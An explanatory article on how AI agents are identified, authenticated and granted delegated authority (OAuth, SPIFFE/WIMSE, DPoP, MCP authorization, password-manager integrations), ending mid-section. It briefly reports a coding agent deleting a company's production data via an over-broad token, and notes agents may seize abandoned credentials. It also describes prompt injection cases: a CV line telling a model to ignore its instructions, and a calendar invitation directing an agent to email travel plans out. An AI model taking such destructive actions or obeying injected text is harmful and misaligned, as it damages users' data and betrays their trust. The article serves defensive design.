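# Identity and permissions for AI agents that act on behalf of people

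## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on a person's behalf?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools or online services. People use agents to read mail, edit code, query databases and buy things. Much of that work requires access to accounts that normally only their owner can use. To act for a person, an agent therefore needs some of that person's authority, in a form that a service can check.

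Suppose a user asks an agent to find a free week in her calendar and book a flight for it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) works through much the same case. The agent can search the web for fares without permission. Before it can read the calendar, the calendar service has to establish whose calendar it is and whether its owner agreed to let this agent see it. The agent doesn't need to add or delete entries. The purchase is harder, because if the user pastes her card number into the agent's instructions and tells it to keep to a budget, only the model's reliability would keep it within budget. South and colleagues would rather have the booking service store the card, recognise the agent and enforce a spending limit itself.

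Authentication means checking who or what is making a request, and authorization means deciding what that requester may do. An airline may be sure that a request comes from the user's agent and still refuse to sell it a business-class seat because the user allowed only economy. South and colleagues add auditability, meaning that every party can inspect the claims and credentials involved and verify that nobody has altered them. In practice, this also calls for an audit log, a lasting record of who did what, for whom and under which authority.

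A credential is data that proves an identity or a right, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a certificate. A principal is any person, organisation or program whose identity and authority a system recognises. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), points out that when an agent works for someone, there are two principals to authenticate, the agent and the user. An airline, for example, needs to know that the software is the agent it appears to be and that the user meant to give it the job.

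### Access without the password

Programs acted for people long before language models existed, and users used to give them their passwords so they could do so. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) set out a standard way to avoid this. In its example, a user wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. With OAuth, she can let the printing service fetch the photos without telling it her password.

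OAuth involves four parties. In the calendar case, the user is the "resource owner", the agent is the "client" and the calendar service is the "resource server". The fourth party is the authorization server, which checks the user's identity, gets her approval and issues the credentials the agent will use. The company that runs the calendar may well run this server too. The user logs in only on the authorization server, so the agent never sees her password. There she will usually see a consent screen, which names the agent and lists the access it requests.

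If she agrees, the authorization server gives the agent an access token, a usually short-lived string of characters that the agent sends to the calendar service with its requests. Each token has a scope, a named limit on what it permits. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft revision of the standard, gives the example of a client that only needs to read data and can request a token that doesn't allow changes. The calendar service has to enforce the scope. If an agent with a read-only token tries to delete a meeting, the service refuses, even if the model has concluded that the user wants it deleted.

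OAuth has no fixed list of scopes. Each authorization server defines its own, so a user whose calendar service offers only "full access" has no narrower choice. OAuth itself also does not authenticate users, so services that need to know who someone is generally add OpenID Connect, a second standard built on OAuth.

### Borrowed login, delegated authority or an account of its own

Some agents get access without OAuth, and some don't use the authority of a particular person. Three arrangements are in use, and they differ in what a service records and in what somebody has to revoke when the agent goes wrong.

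| Arrangement | What the agent uses | Name in the service's log | What to revoke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowed login (impersonation) | The user's password or open session | The user's alone | The password or session |
| Delegated authority (delegation) | A token that the user approved | The user's, plus the agent's if the service records it | The user's grant to that agent |
| The agent's own account | Credentials that belong to the agent | The agent's | The agent's account or identity |

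An agent can borrow a user's login with almost no preparation. The user types her password into a chat, runs the agent on her laptop under her own account, or lets it drive a browser in which she has already logged in. Agents that click through web pages bypass the controls that services place on their APIs, the interfaces through which programs make requests. South considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. If the agent books the wrong flight, the airline's records show that the customer booked it. Hardt and colleagues note that a user who has shared her password with several programs can shut one of them out only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too.

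Under delegation, the agent acts for the user but stays identifiable as a separate party. Microsoft's Agent Service does this by exchanging the user's login token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the permissions the user delegated. The agent can then access only what the user is allowed to access and has agreed to share. The user can stop the agent by revoking the permissions she delegated to it, without changing her password or disrupting her other programs, although a token the agent already has may work until it expires.

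South reports that when a user delegates a task to an agent, services often record the agent's requests just as they would record the user's own. An investigator can tell the two apart afterwards only if the credential named both the user and the agent and the service recorded both names.

The third arrangement suits agents that work for a team, or that run at night with nobody logged in. Anthropic sells such an agent, Claude Tag, which people call on in the workplace chat program Slack. In shared channels it posts as the Claude app, and its code changes on GitHub appear under the Claude GitHub App. In other tools it uses a service account, which an administrator sets up for software rather than a person. Revoking this identity ends the agent's access everywhere the identity was in use, according to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*. Microsoft also issues "agent identities" that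 can hold their own access rights, and its log entries show whether an agent, an agent's user account or something else was involved. The drawback is that an agent's name in a log doesn't show who asked for the work. Claude Tag partly helps with this on GitHub by linking its proposed changes to the Slack conversation they came from.

A single product can also mix these arrangements. When a user sends Claude Tag a private message, it works through her own connected accounts, and most of the results carry her name. But if she requests a code change there, GitHub shows the Claude app as the author, even though the agent could reach only the repositories she had connected. The name in a log therefore doesn't always show whose authority the agent used. The arrangements can change over time, too. According to *Claude Tag*, a web guide to the product, users' personal connections have also worked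 in shared channels since September 2026, for requests they make themselves.

### Why passwords, shared accounts and long-lived keys serve agents badly

In *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) complain that agents have revived password sharing, which security specialists have long warned against. They drew on talks with people in the industry and on public comments about a February concept paper, which received over 600 formal responses according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). They give no figures for how common each bad practice is, so their post is best read as a well-informed description of current habits.

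Fisher and Galluzzo start with accountability. When a person and an agent share an account, or two agents do, nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted. This is worst where the parties need non-repudiation, meaning evidence good enough that someone who made a payment or released a health record cannot later deny it. Companies can give their own agents separate identities, but a shop or a bank has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves. If a customer has given an agent her password, the business may not realise that an agent is involved. They expect people to keep sharing passwords with consumer agents until secure methods are also easy to use.

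An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with its requests. Developers like keys because they make it quick to get a prototype running, but a key does not prove identity, so anyone who copies it can use it. A key also typically gives access to the whole service. NIST also finds keys stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. A long-lived access token is somewhat better because it can carry a scope, which limits what it can be used for, but an ordinary token still works for anyone who holds it.

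Long-lived keys are a particularly poor fit for agents, because a key with no expiry date will outlast both the task and the agent. Some agents exist for only a few minutes, and Microsoft describes automated workflows that may create and destroy an agent thousands of times a day.

PocketOS, which makes software mainly for car rental firms, kept a token just for adding and removing web domains at its hosting provider, Railway. According to the company's account in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Railway gave no warning during the token's creation that it carried authority over the entire API, including the power to delete stored data. A coding agent used the token to delete production data in nine seconds.

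Replacing old keys with modern tokens would not have prevented this if the new tokens had carried equally broad permissions. NIST makes the same point about organisations that adopt up-to-date authorization systems and then grant sweeping, role-based permissions.

### What agents add to an old problem

Leaked keys and excessive permissions caused security incidents well before there were agents. But an ordinary program does much the same thing each time its user presses a button, and the button press is fair evidence of what she wanted. An agent has less clear evidence to work from. In one of South's examples, it receives a scanned invoice and a spoken command, and has to work out what the user is asking for, how much authority she meant to give and which steps to take. NIST warns that an agent may try several ways to reach its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected it to use. Even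 a tightly restricted agent may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain wider access.

Agents are also fast. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget towards whatever draws the most clicks. Within seconds, the agent could turn that instruction into hundreds of requests to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds, too many for a person to check one at a time.

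The usual precaution is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the authority its task needs. For the flight-booking agent, this means a read-only calendar token, so the agent cannot delete meetings by mistake. If Railway and PocketOS had followed this principle, the stored token would have worked only for changing domains.

Least privilege is a weaker defence when somebody deliberately misleads the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone tries to make an agent act against its user's wishes by placing text in material it reads. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview.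 This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it, with nothing inside the model enforcing a boundary between the two.

Computer security has long called a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had special permission to write in its home directory, which held statistics about its use and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler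 overwrote the bills.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using when it opened a file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. If the user has to supply a capability for the output file, he cannot direct the compiler to a file he has no right to write to.

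An agent that reads mail and calendars is in much the same position as that compiler. Suppose a stranger sends the user an invitation whose description instructs her agent to email her travel plans to an outside address. The stranger has no right to see those plans, but the agent is allowed to read them and may also be allowed to send email. If it complies, every check succeeds, because the agent is authentic and each step is within its scope.

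David C argues that this case is harder than Hardy's because engineers can repair a conventional confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". David C advises limiting the damage with controls outside the model, and endorses the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Under that rule, the agent could still read the stranger's invitation, but it could not email the user's travel plans while doing so. Some risk would remain, and David C thinks a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate it.

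## How does an agent prove which agent it is?

A service can treat an agent as a separate party only if the agent has a name and the service can check that the name is genuine. Ordinary server programs have had the same need for years, because they call one another with nobody present to type a password. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose reusing for agents what engineers built for those programs. They treat an agent as a "workload", the industry's word for a running program that does a job, and they deliberately invent no new protocol. Their document is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards. The group includes employees of Amazon's cloud business, Okta and OpenAI.

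The draft arranges the parts in a stack, with an identifier at the bottom, then a credential that ties the identifier to the agent, then provisioning (getting the credential to the agent), then authentication. Authorization comes above all of these, so a mistake lower down undermines every decision about what the agent may do.

### A name and a key

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely deployed system for naming programs and giving them credentials. The flight-booking agent might have the SPIFFE identifier `spiffe://travel.example/agents/flight-booker`. The prefix `spiffe://` marks the string as a SPIFFE name. The trust domain, `travel.example`, is the organisation or system that issues the names, and a service has to trust that domain's signing keys to check one. The rest is a path that identifies one workload within the domain. The travel company chooses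 the wording of the path, so "flight-booker" doesn't guarantee anything about what the program does.

Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, a broad format of which SPIFFE's is one version. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is the IETF working group on how programs identify themselves across systems. The identifier has to stay the same for as long as the identity exists, because access rules and audit logs use it to refer to the agent.

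An identifier isn't secret, so any program could put it in a request. The agent therefore needs a credential that ties the identifier to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs data with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but cannot produce them. The trust domain signs the credential, which contains the identifier, the public key and an expiry time. The credential can be an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, or a Workload Identity Token, a small signed file the agent sends with its requests.

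### How a new program gets its first credential

The platform that runs a newly started program inspects it from outside to establish that it really is the flight-booker. The program can't present a password unless a developer has stored one in it, and a stored password would be one more long-lived secret that could leak.

SPIRE, a common implementation of SPIFFE, works roughly as follows. An administrator first writes a rule, such as one that allows a program running from a particular software image, under a particular system account, to have the flight-booker identifier. When the program starts, it requests a credential from a SPIRE helper on the same machine. The helper identifies the calling process through the operating system and looks up its image and account through the platform, rather than relying on information supplied by the program. If the image and account match the rule, the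 trust domain's server signs a short-lived certificate for a newly generated key.

Kasselman and colleagues call this step posture assessment and don't prescribe a method. Evidence might come from a security chip, a measurement of the software, records of where the software came from, or the platform's own data about where the program is running. A risky deployment may need several kinds of evidence. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, how long the credential lasts and which identifier it contains.

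A successful check shows that the expected program is running in the expected place, but it doesn't show what the model has been reading. The flight-booker would pass every check even if it were following instructions hidden in a stranger's calendar invitation.

The checks are also weaker on a laptop than in a data centre, because whoever controls the laptop can interfere with the operating system the checks rely on. The IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the notes of a June meeting about the draft, mentions that the software companies use to manage employees' devices could provide evidence on laptops. NIST expects people to keep running agents locally, even though many in the industry think cloud deployment is safer. It recommends confining local agents in a sandbox or a hardened harness (the software around the model that runs its tool calls and can refuse them).

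Short-lived credentials need frequent replacement, which engineers call rotation. If the flight-booker's certificate lasts an hour, the helper might repeat the checks and fetch a new certificate, with a new key, after thirty minutes, while the agent keeps working. If an administrator has deleted the rule by then, renewal fails and the agent loses its access when the current certificate expires, without anyone notifying each service. Kasselman and colleagues present this as an alternative to explicit revocation. Automatic renewal also prevents the outages that happen when somebody forgets to renew a certificate by hand. But an hour still gives a misbehaving agent plenty of time to cause harm, since the coding agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds.

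### Why a stolen token works for the thief

Engineers call an ordinary access token a bearer token because it works for whoever holds it. If a thief copies the flight-booker's calendar token from a log file, the calendar service can't detect the theft, because the thief's request contains exactly what the agent's would.

A key-bound token, by contrast, names a public key, and the service accepts it only with a fresh signature made with the matching private key. This is called proof of possession. The thief who copied the token out of the log can't produce the signature without that private key. The protection fails if the thief gets the key too, so Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping keys in security chips or isolated storage where available. A chip can stop an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who has taken over the agent's machine may still be able to use the chip to make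 signatures.

There are three main ways to supply the proof.

Mutual TLS identifies the agent while the connection is being set up. TLS is the encryption behind web addresses that start with "https", and normally only the website presents a certificate. Under mutual TLS, the agent also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key, so the service knows which agent is using the connection. This is harder for large services, which rarely receive connections directly. They sit behind proxies, gateways and load balancers, which often end the encrypted connection and open a new one. The program that handles the request then receives a connection from the proxy instead of the agent.

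Signed HTTP requests avoid this because the signature is part of the request and stays valid when the connection changes. In the WIMSE version, the agent signs the type of request, the path, a fingerprint of the content and its own identity token, so an intermediary that alters the content breaks the signature. The path doesn't include the name of the site, however, so signing the path alone doesn't identify the site the agent meant to reach. According to the IETF's notes of a WIMSE meeting in July 2026, the editors have added a field for the intended recipient, which stays valid even when a proxy rewrites the address. They also found that somebody could attach a genuine signed response to the wrong request, so the response's signature now includes a value copied from the request.

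A signed request doesn't depend on a particular connection, so anyone who captures one can try to send it again. To guard against this, services accept a signature only once, only for a short time, and only if the request names them as the recipient.

The third method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), is an extension of OAuth. The agent generates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the access token to the public key. With each request, the agent sends a small signed proof containing the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. NIST recommends DPoP and similar methods because they can block many kinds of token theft. The proof doesn't cover the content of the request, so it protects less against tampering than a full signature. DPoP also doesn't establish the agent's identity. Because the agent made the key itself and nobody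 vouched for it, the service can tell that the program using the token is the one that obtained it, but not which program that is. WIMSE's equivalent, the Workload Proof Token, uses a key that comes with an identity from the trust domain.

A company may well need several of these. In the July notes, Brian Campbell, who edits several of the specifications, suggests roughly that OAuth be used at the outer boundary of a trust domain and WIMSE inside it. Yaron Sheffer, who edits the one on signed requests, wants the working group to take on the agent draft, but complained in June that it felt like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted it to explain whether either family would be enough on its own. Several of the underlying WIMSE specifications were still unfinished in July, although the credential format had reached the group's final review. Companies that rely on tokens in the meantime can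 consult the guidelines on protecting them from misuse that NIST (2026) finalised in September.

### What is being identified?

A name such as "flight-booker" could refer to several things, and a service may care about any of them.

| What the identifier names | Example | What a service could use it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product | A vendor's travel assistant | Showing a name on the consent screen, or blocking the product |
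| The deployed program | One company's installation of the assistant | Applying that company's access rules |
| The running instance | The copy that started at 9.05 this morning | Stopping one copy, or tracing what it did |
| A sub-agent | A helper that this copy started to compare fares | Telling the helper's requests from its parent's |
| The model | The language model that chooses the actions | Investigating a sudden change in behaviour |

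A SPIFFE identifier usually names a deployed program, though a company can put an instance number in the path. It doesn't normally name the model. In the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the model is a separate service that the agent calls and has to authenticate to. An operator could therefore replace the model and keep the same identifier and credentials. A bank that had tested the agent with the old model would still see the same name in its logs. The draft allows a credential to carry extra attributes, which could include the model's version, but it doesn't require the version to be included.

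OAuth is vaguer still, because its "client ID" may refer to a product that millions of people have installed or to a single installation. The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this at a joint session in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports from the meeting that people have not clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. She also thinks the right answer depends on the purpose. Someone settling who pays for a mistaken purchase needs different information from a website operator trying to serve agents more efficiently. In some cases a service may not need to identify the agent at all, because it can check that a request carries the necessary authority without knowing who gave it.

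Engineers also disagree about whether agents are workloads. At the July meeting, the draft's presenter, Yaroslav Rosomakho, said that people sometimes wrongly treat agents as humans. Most of those who spoke supported the draft, including a participant from OpenAI, and one of the chairs planned to ask soon whether the group should adopt it. One participant opposed adoption at that stage because the draft "conflates" definitions. Another asked whether something that has only a client ID and a secret is a workload at all. This matters in practice because the method for issuing credentials depends on a platform that can inspect the program and vouch for it, and an assistant installed on someone's own computer may have no such platform. The narrower claim that the draft suits agents running on managed infrastructure seems easier to defend.

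Sub-agents are harder to identify. An agent with a large task may split it among several helpers. Karthik Rampalli told the July meeting that these helpers commonly use the parent agent's credentials, so every request seems to an outside service to come from the parent. If a helper that reads untrusted web pages starts sending odd requests, the service can't block it without blocking the rest. Rampalli's proposal, PEDIGREE, would record each time one agent hands work to another. A listener asked how a helper could share a key-bound credential. A helper on a separate machine couldn't, unless somebody copied the key or the parent signed on its behalf, but one that runs inside the parent's own process may be able to use the key directly. Even under the rule that every agent must have exactly one identifier, somebody still has to decide whether such a helper counts as a separate agent.

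### When agent and service have never met

With OAuth, a developer traditionally registers a program with a service in advance by filling in a form. The developer receives a client ID, which the program presents whenever it asks for access. This works for a calendar company that deals with a few hundred developers, but it works badly for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anyone can run an MCP server, the program that offers the tools, so a user can connect her agent to a server that the agent's developer has never heard of and hasn't registered with.

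Dynamic registration lets the agent's software register itself with the authorization server. The software sends a name and a return address, and immediately gets a new client ID. The server will send the user's browser to the return address after the user approves the request. If the server accepts registrations from anybody, the ID is nearly anonymous. An attacker can register under the name of a well-known assistant, and the user will see that name on the consent screen. If the server blocks the attacker's ID, the attacker can register again and get another. Every installation of legitimate software may also register separately, so records accumulate on the server with no reliable way to group them by product.

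Client ID metadata documents deal with much of this by using a web address as the client ID. The developer publishes a short file at that address, on a site it controls, listing the program's name and permitted return addresses. An authorization server fetches the file when it first receives a request from the program. An impostor can copy the client ID, but the server will send its response only to a return address listed in the file, and the impostor normally doesn't control those addresses. The server can also trust or block all programs from a particular site.

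This protection is weaker for agents on a user's own computer, which often give a return address on that computer. Another program there could present the copied ID and pick up the response. Controlling a website also doesn't prove that its owner is honest, and an attacker can buy a domain that looks much like a famous one. Because every copy of a product can share one file, the client ID identifies the product but not the individual copy. The IETF's June notes describe the documents as still "emerging" within OAuth. At the July meeting, editors agreed that they could reuse parts of the idea in their proposal for finding out how to verify another organisation's trust domain.

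### Agent directories and NIST's project

A company has more control over its own agents, since it can list them in a directory and refuse access to any that aren't listed. Microsoft's version, Entra Agent ID, keeps agents' identities in the same directory as employees' accounts. Administrators create the identities from a "blueprint", which describes a kind of agent. A rule attached to the blueprint applies to every agent made from it. The directory can therefore distinguish a kind of agent from an individual agent, which a bare client ID does not.

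Each agent's record also has a sponsor field. The sponsor is the person or group responsible for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether the company still needs it. A separate owner manages the technical settings. When an unfamiliar agent turns up in a log, an investigator can look up the sponsor and ask what the agent is for. The sponsor may know nothing about the logged request, though, because any of the agent's users could have made it. The field also becomes outdated if nobody updates it when a sponsor changes jobs.

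Other services have to learn when a directory adds or removes an agent. NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), mentions an existing standard that might notify them, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM). Companies already use SCIM to create and delete employees' accounts across many services at once. The paper proposes a project to show, with commercially available products, how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Its candidates include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE.

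The paper mostly asks questions, including what information an agent's identity must contain and whether that information should be fixed or change with each task. It also asks whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce this. Other questions cover what strong authentication for an agent would look like and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. The draft from Kasselman and colleagues answers some of these questions with a stable identifier and short-lived keys, but its editors were still arguing for the basic approach in the summer.

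Booth and colleagues limit the initial project to agents inside companies and set aside external agents from untrusted sources. This makes the work manageable but postpones the case where a shop or bank deals with a customer's agent for the first time. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to give agents authenticators bound to a user's identity. In August, NIST described that work as early-stage. NIST also promised a follow-up on the principles behind a durable design, which it published on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

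### Using a password without seeing it

Most websites require a user name and password and don't accept SPIFFE certificates or Workload Identity Tokens, so an agent working on such a site has to get through the login page. If the user types her password into the chat, it becomes part of the model's input. The model might then repeat it in an answer or send it to an attacker after a prompt injection, and the password may also end up in the AI provider's logs.

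In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to the agent's credentials or to any that its tools need. The model can work without them because it doesn't contact websites itself. It produces text requesting an action, and other software carries the action out. That software can add the password when it contacts the website and return only the result to the model.

Password managers have begun to sell or give away tools that do this. Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* introduces the Agent Access SDK, a free developer toolkit whose code is public. The user first installs a command-line program and approves a pairing between her agent and her password manager. When the agent needs to log in somewhere, it sends an encrypted request for a specific credential. The user approves the request in the command-line program, and the credential comes back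 encrypted. The toolkit then starts a new program and passes it the credential as an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. That program logs in and does the work. The process repeats each time the agent needs a credential.

An environment variable keeps the password out of the conversation, but any program that receives the variable can read the password. If the agent can choose which program to start, it could choose one that prints its environment variables, and the password would then appear in output that the model reads. The password's secrecy therefore depends on which programs the harness lets the agent run. Bitwarden also supports a stricter arrangement through OneCLI, an open-source gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to other services and fetches the necessary key from the password manager, so the agent never receives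 it. Bitwarden calls the toolkit a very early alpha version and advises testers to use sample data and avoid production systems.

1Password for Claude, from the password manager company 1Password, handles logins in a web browser and draws on several of the ideas above. When Anthropic's Claude app requests pairing with 1Password on a Mac, 1Password first identifies the product by having the operating system check the app's code signature, which shows who published the app and that nobody has altered it since. The signature must come from Anthropic's verified developer account, and the app must be on 1Password's list of approved partners. The user then confirms the pairing.

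The next step identifies the individual agent session. Each time Claude starts a new session, the app names it and 1Password issues cryptographic keys for it. Every later request must include proof that the session holds those keys, and one session cannot see credentials that the user released to another. 1Password has to trust the Claude app to identify each session correctly.

When the agent reaches a login page, it sends 1Password a description of what it wants to do, perhaps with a short reason. A manipulated agent could have written anything there, so 1Password uses the text only to look for matching logins and shows it to the user as plain text. The user can approve the suggested login, pick a different one or refuse. If they approve, the 1Password app sends the login through an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension. The extension holds the login in memory, never on disk,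 and deletes it when the agent reports that the task is complete, when the browser closes or after nine hours, whichever comes first.

Filling in the login form is the riskiest step, because the password must then be on a page that the agent can normally read. 1Password fills in a login only on a page that matches the website saved with it, which should defeat a fake airline site. The agent stops reading the page while 1Password enters the password, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it fails, 1Password clears the fields before the agent resumes reading. The agent receives only the result of the login and the title, user name and website of the items the user approved. This step appears to depend on Anthropic's software actually stopping the agent from reading the page when it should.

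If all of this works, the model cannot leak the password, the AI provider never receives it, and the agent cannot use it on another site or save it for later. This is safer than pasting a password into a chat, but 1Password acknowledges remaining risks. Malware already running under the user's account could interfere with the process. The website's own scripts can read the password once it is in the form, as they can when a person types it. A compromised Claude app could request logins the user doesn't need, although the user would still have to approve each one.

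The largest gap comes after login. The browser now has an open session with the airline, and the agent can do anything in it that the user could do by clicking. If the agent follows a malicious message on the page and cancels her return flight, the password manager won't be involved, because cancelling requires no further password. 1Password leaves it to the agent product's safeguards to control what the agent does at this stage. The agent has proved to 1Password which app and session it is, but the airline receives only the user's login and none of that proof.

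## How does a person hand an agent part of their authority, and take it back?

To avoid borrowing the user's login, an agent can get an OAuth access token, usually through a procedure called the authorization code flow. If the flight-booker needs to read the user's calendar, it goes like this:

1. The agent opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The link contains the agent's client ID, the scope it wants, its return address, and a fingerprint of a random secret that the agent has just generated.
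2. The user logs in on that page, reads the consent screen and approves. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging in with a passkey or another method that a fake login page can't capture.
3. The server sends the browser to the agent's return address with a one-time code attached.
4. The agent sends the code straight to the server, along with the random secret, and proves its identity with its own credentials.
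5. The server checks that the secret matches the fingerprint from step 1. If it does, the server returns an access token and sometimes a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent can exchange for new access tokens.
6. The agent sends the access token to the calendar service with its request, and the service returns the calendar entries.

The server sends a code rather than the token through the browser, because other programs may be able to see what passes through it. A thief who copies the code can't use it without the secret. This protection, called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), doesn't help against an impostor that starts the flow itself, because the impostor then knows the secret.

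### What the token contains

Many authorization servers issue access tokens as JSON Web Tokens, which are lists of named values, called claims, with the server's signature. Without its signature, the flight-booker's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.calendar.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "client_id": "flight-booker",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://travel.example/agents/flight-booker" },
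  "aud": "api.calendar.example",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The issuer, `iss`, is the authorization server. The subject, `sub`, is the user whose authority the agent is using. `client_id` identifies the software that obtained the token, and `act`, short for actor, identifies whoever is using the authority now. Here both identify the same agent, and many servers would leave `act` out. `act` becomes useful when one agent passes work to another. The audience, `aud`, is the only service that should accept the token. `scope` limits the agent to reading. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, in this case 10.05 UTC on 5 December 2026.

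The calendar service can check the signature by itself with the authorization server's public key. Other servers issue opaque tokens, random-looking strings that the calendar service can interpret only by querying the authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues prefer opaque tokens where privacy matters, because anyone who gets hold of a typical signed token can read the claims inside it.

Under impersonation, the same user's token might look like this:

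```json
{
  "iss": "login.calendar.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "client_id": "calendar-website",
  "aud": "api.calendar.example",
  "scope": "calendar.full",
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The calendar's own website might use this after the user logs in, and an agent that controls her browser can use it too. Its contents are genuine but don't show that an agent is involved, so the service can't enforce a rule that agents may not delete meetings.

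### Three tokens for an outside service

An ordinary access token works well when a service already trusts the server that issued it. A service that hasn't dealt with an agent before may need more information about both the agent and the user. South and colleagues propose giving the service three tokens, using OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth.

| Token | Where it comes from | What a third party can verify |
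| --- | --- | --- |
| User's ID token | An OpenID provider, such as Google, where the user logs in | That the provider has authenticated this user |
| Agent-ID token | The provider's registration of the agent, which the agent's vendor can arrange automatically | Which agent this is, and what its registration says about its abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | The user, who signs it | That this user authorised this agent, for what purpose and until when |

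The delegation token refers to the user's ID token and the agent's, for instance by including their fingerprints, so an agent can't combine its own identity with a stranger's ID token. It can also include a summary of the agent's goal, an address for checking whether the user has revoked the delegation, and an address for reporting what the agent did.

South and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses in a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in as the doctor, so the portal gives it a patient's full records, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent can't process. It bases its diagnosis on the text and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the Agent-ID token had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

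People also have a legal reason to want the delegation token. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider would think it had authorised, even if it never authorised them. South and colleagues hope that outsiders could use the token to check the delegation and rely less on appearances.

The proposal is an untested design with several open problems. The user may have to sign in separately for every service, much as people do when they set up a new email program. The agent could avoid this by presenting the delegation token directly, but the service would then have less assurance that the token is still valid. The OpenID provider could also track which services each agent visits. Using a different pseudonym for each service would reduce the tracking but make the system more complicated.

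One alternative is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that its holder can disclose in part without involving a central provider each time. South and colleagues think it protects privacy better but would need more work on renewal and revocation. With either approach, most people don't have a signing key suited to authorising agents. An app would probably have to keep one for them, and anyone who took over the app could then sign delegations in their name.

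### The rules in the Model Context Protocol

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server also has to handle agents it has no prior connection with, so MCP's rules specify some details that OAuth leaves open. The current version is dated 28 July 2026, and its maintainers plan to release the next one on 30 March 2027. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and covers servers that agents reach over the web. A server that runs as a local program beside the agent should instead take its credentials from its environment.

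The agent's software first calls the MCP server without a token. The server rejects the call and replies with the address of a file that identifies its authorization server. The reply should also list the scopes the request needs. The software then obtains a client ID and runs the authorization code flow, with some extra checks.

The software has to specify which MCP server it will connect to, both when it opens the browser and when it redeems the code. The MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and it must not pass the agent's token to another service. If services didn't check which server a token was issued for, a malicious weather server could use the token it received from a user's agent to read her calendar.

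Before it opens the browser, the software also records which authorization server it chose. If the response identifies a different server, the software has to discard the response. This stops a mix-up attack, in which a dishonest authorization server tricks the software into sending it a code that came from an honest one. Authorization servers are currently advised but not required to identify themselves in the response, though the maintainers expect to make this mandatory.

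If the agent has a token for reading files and later tries to change one, the server should refuse and list the scopes that the change requires. The software then requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. This lets the agent start with little access, but scopes accumulate because nothing in the procedure removes the write access after the agent has finished the change. When a server doesn't specify which scopes a first request needs, the software requests every scope the server lists as supported, so the agent's initial access is limited only if the server's developers have kept that list short.

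These rules are designed for a person at a browser who can approve access. In a roadmap updated in November, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers acknowledge that the caller is increasingly a cloud program working for someone who isn't present. They report that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. Their plans include finishing MCP's version of DPoP, the method for tying a token to a key, and providing a standard way for agents to connect under their own identity or a user's.

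### Access across company boundaries

Separate consent screens are also a burden inside companies. If 500 employees each connect an agent to ten outside tools, they have to approve access 5,000 times, and some may connect a personal account by mistake. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced that an MCP extension for this problem had become stable in June. The extension moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that runs its employees' single sign-on.

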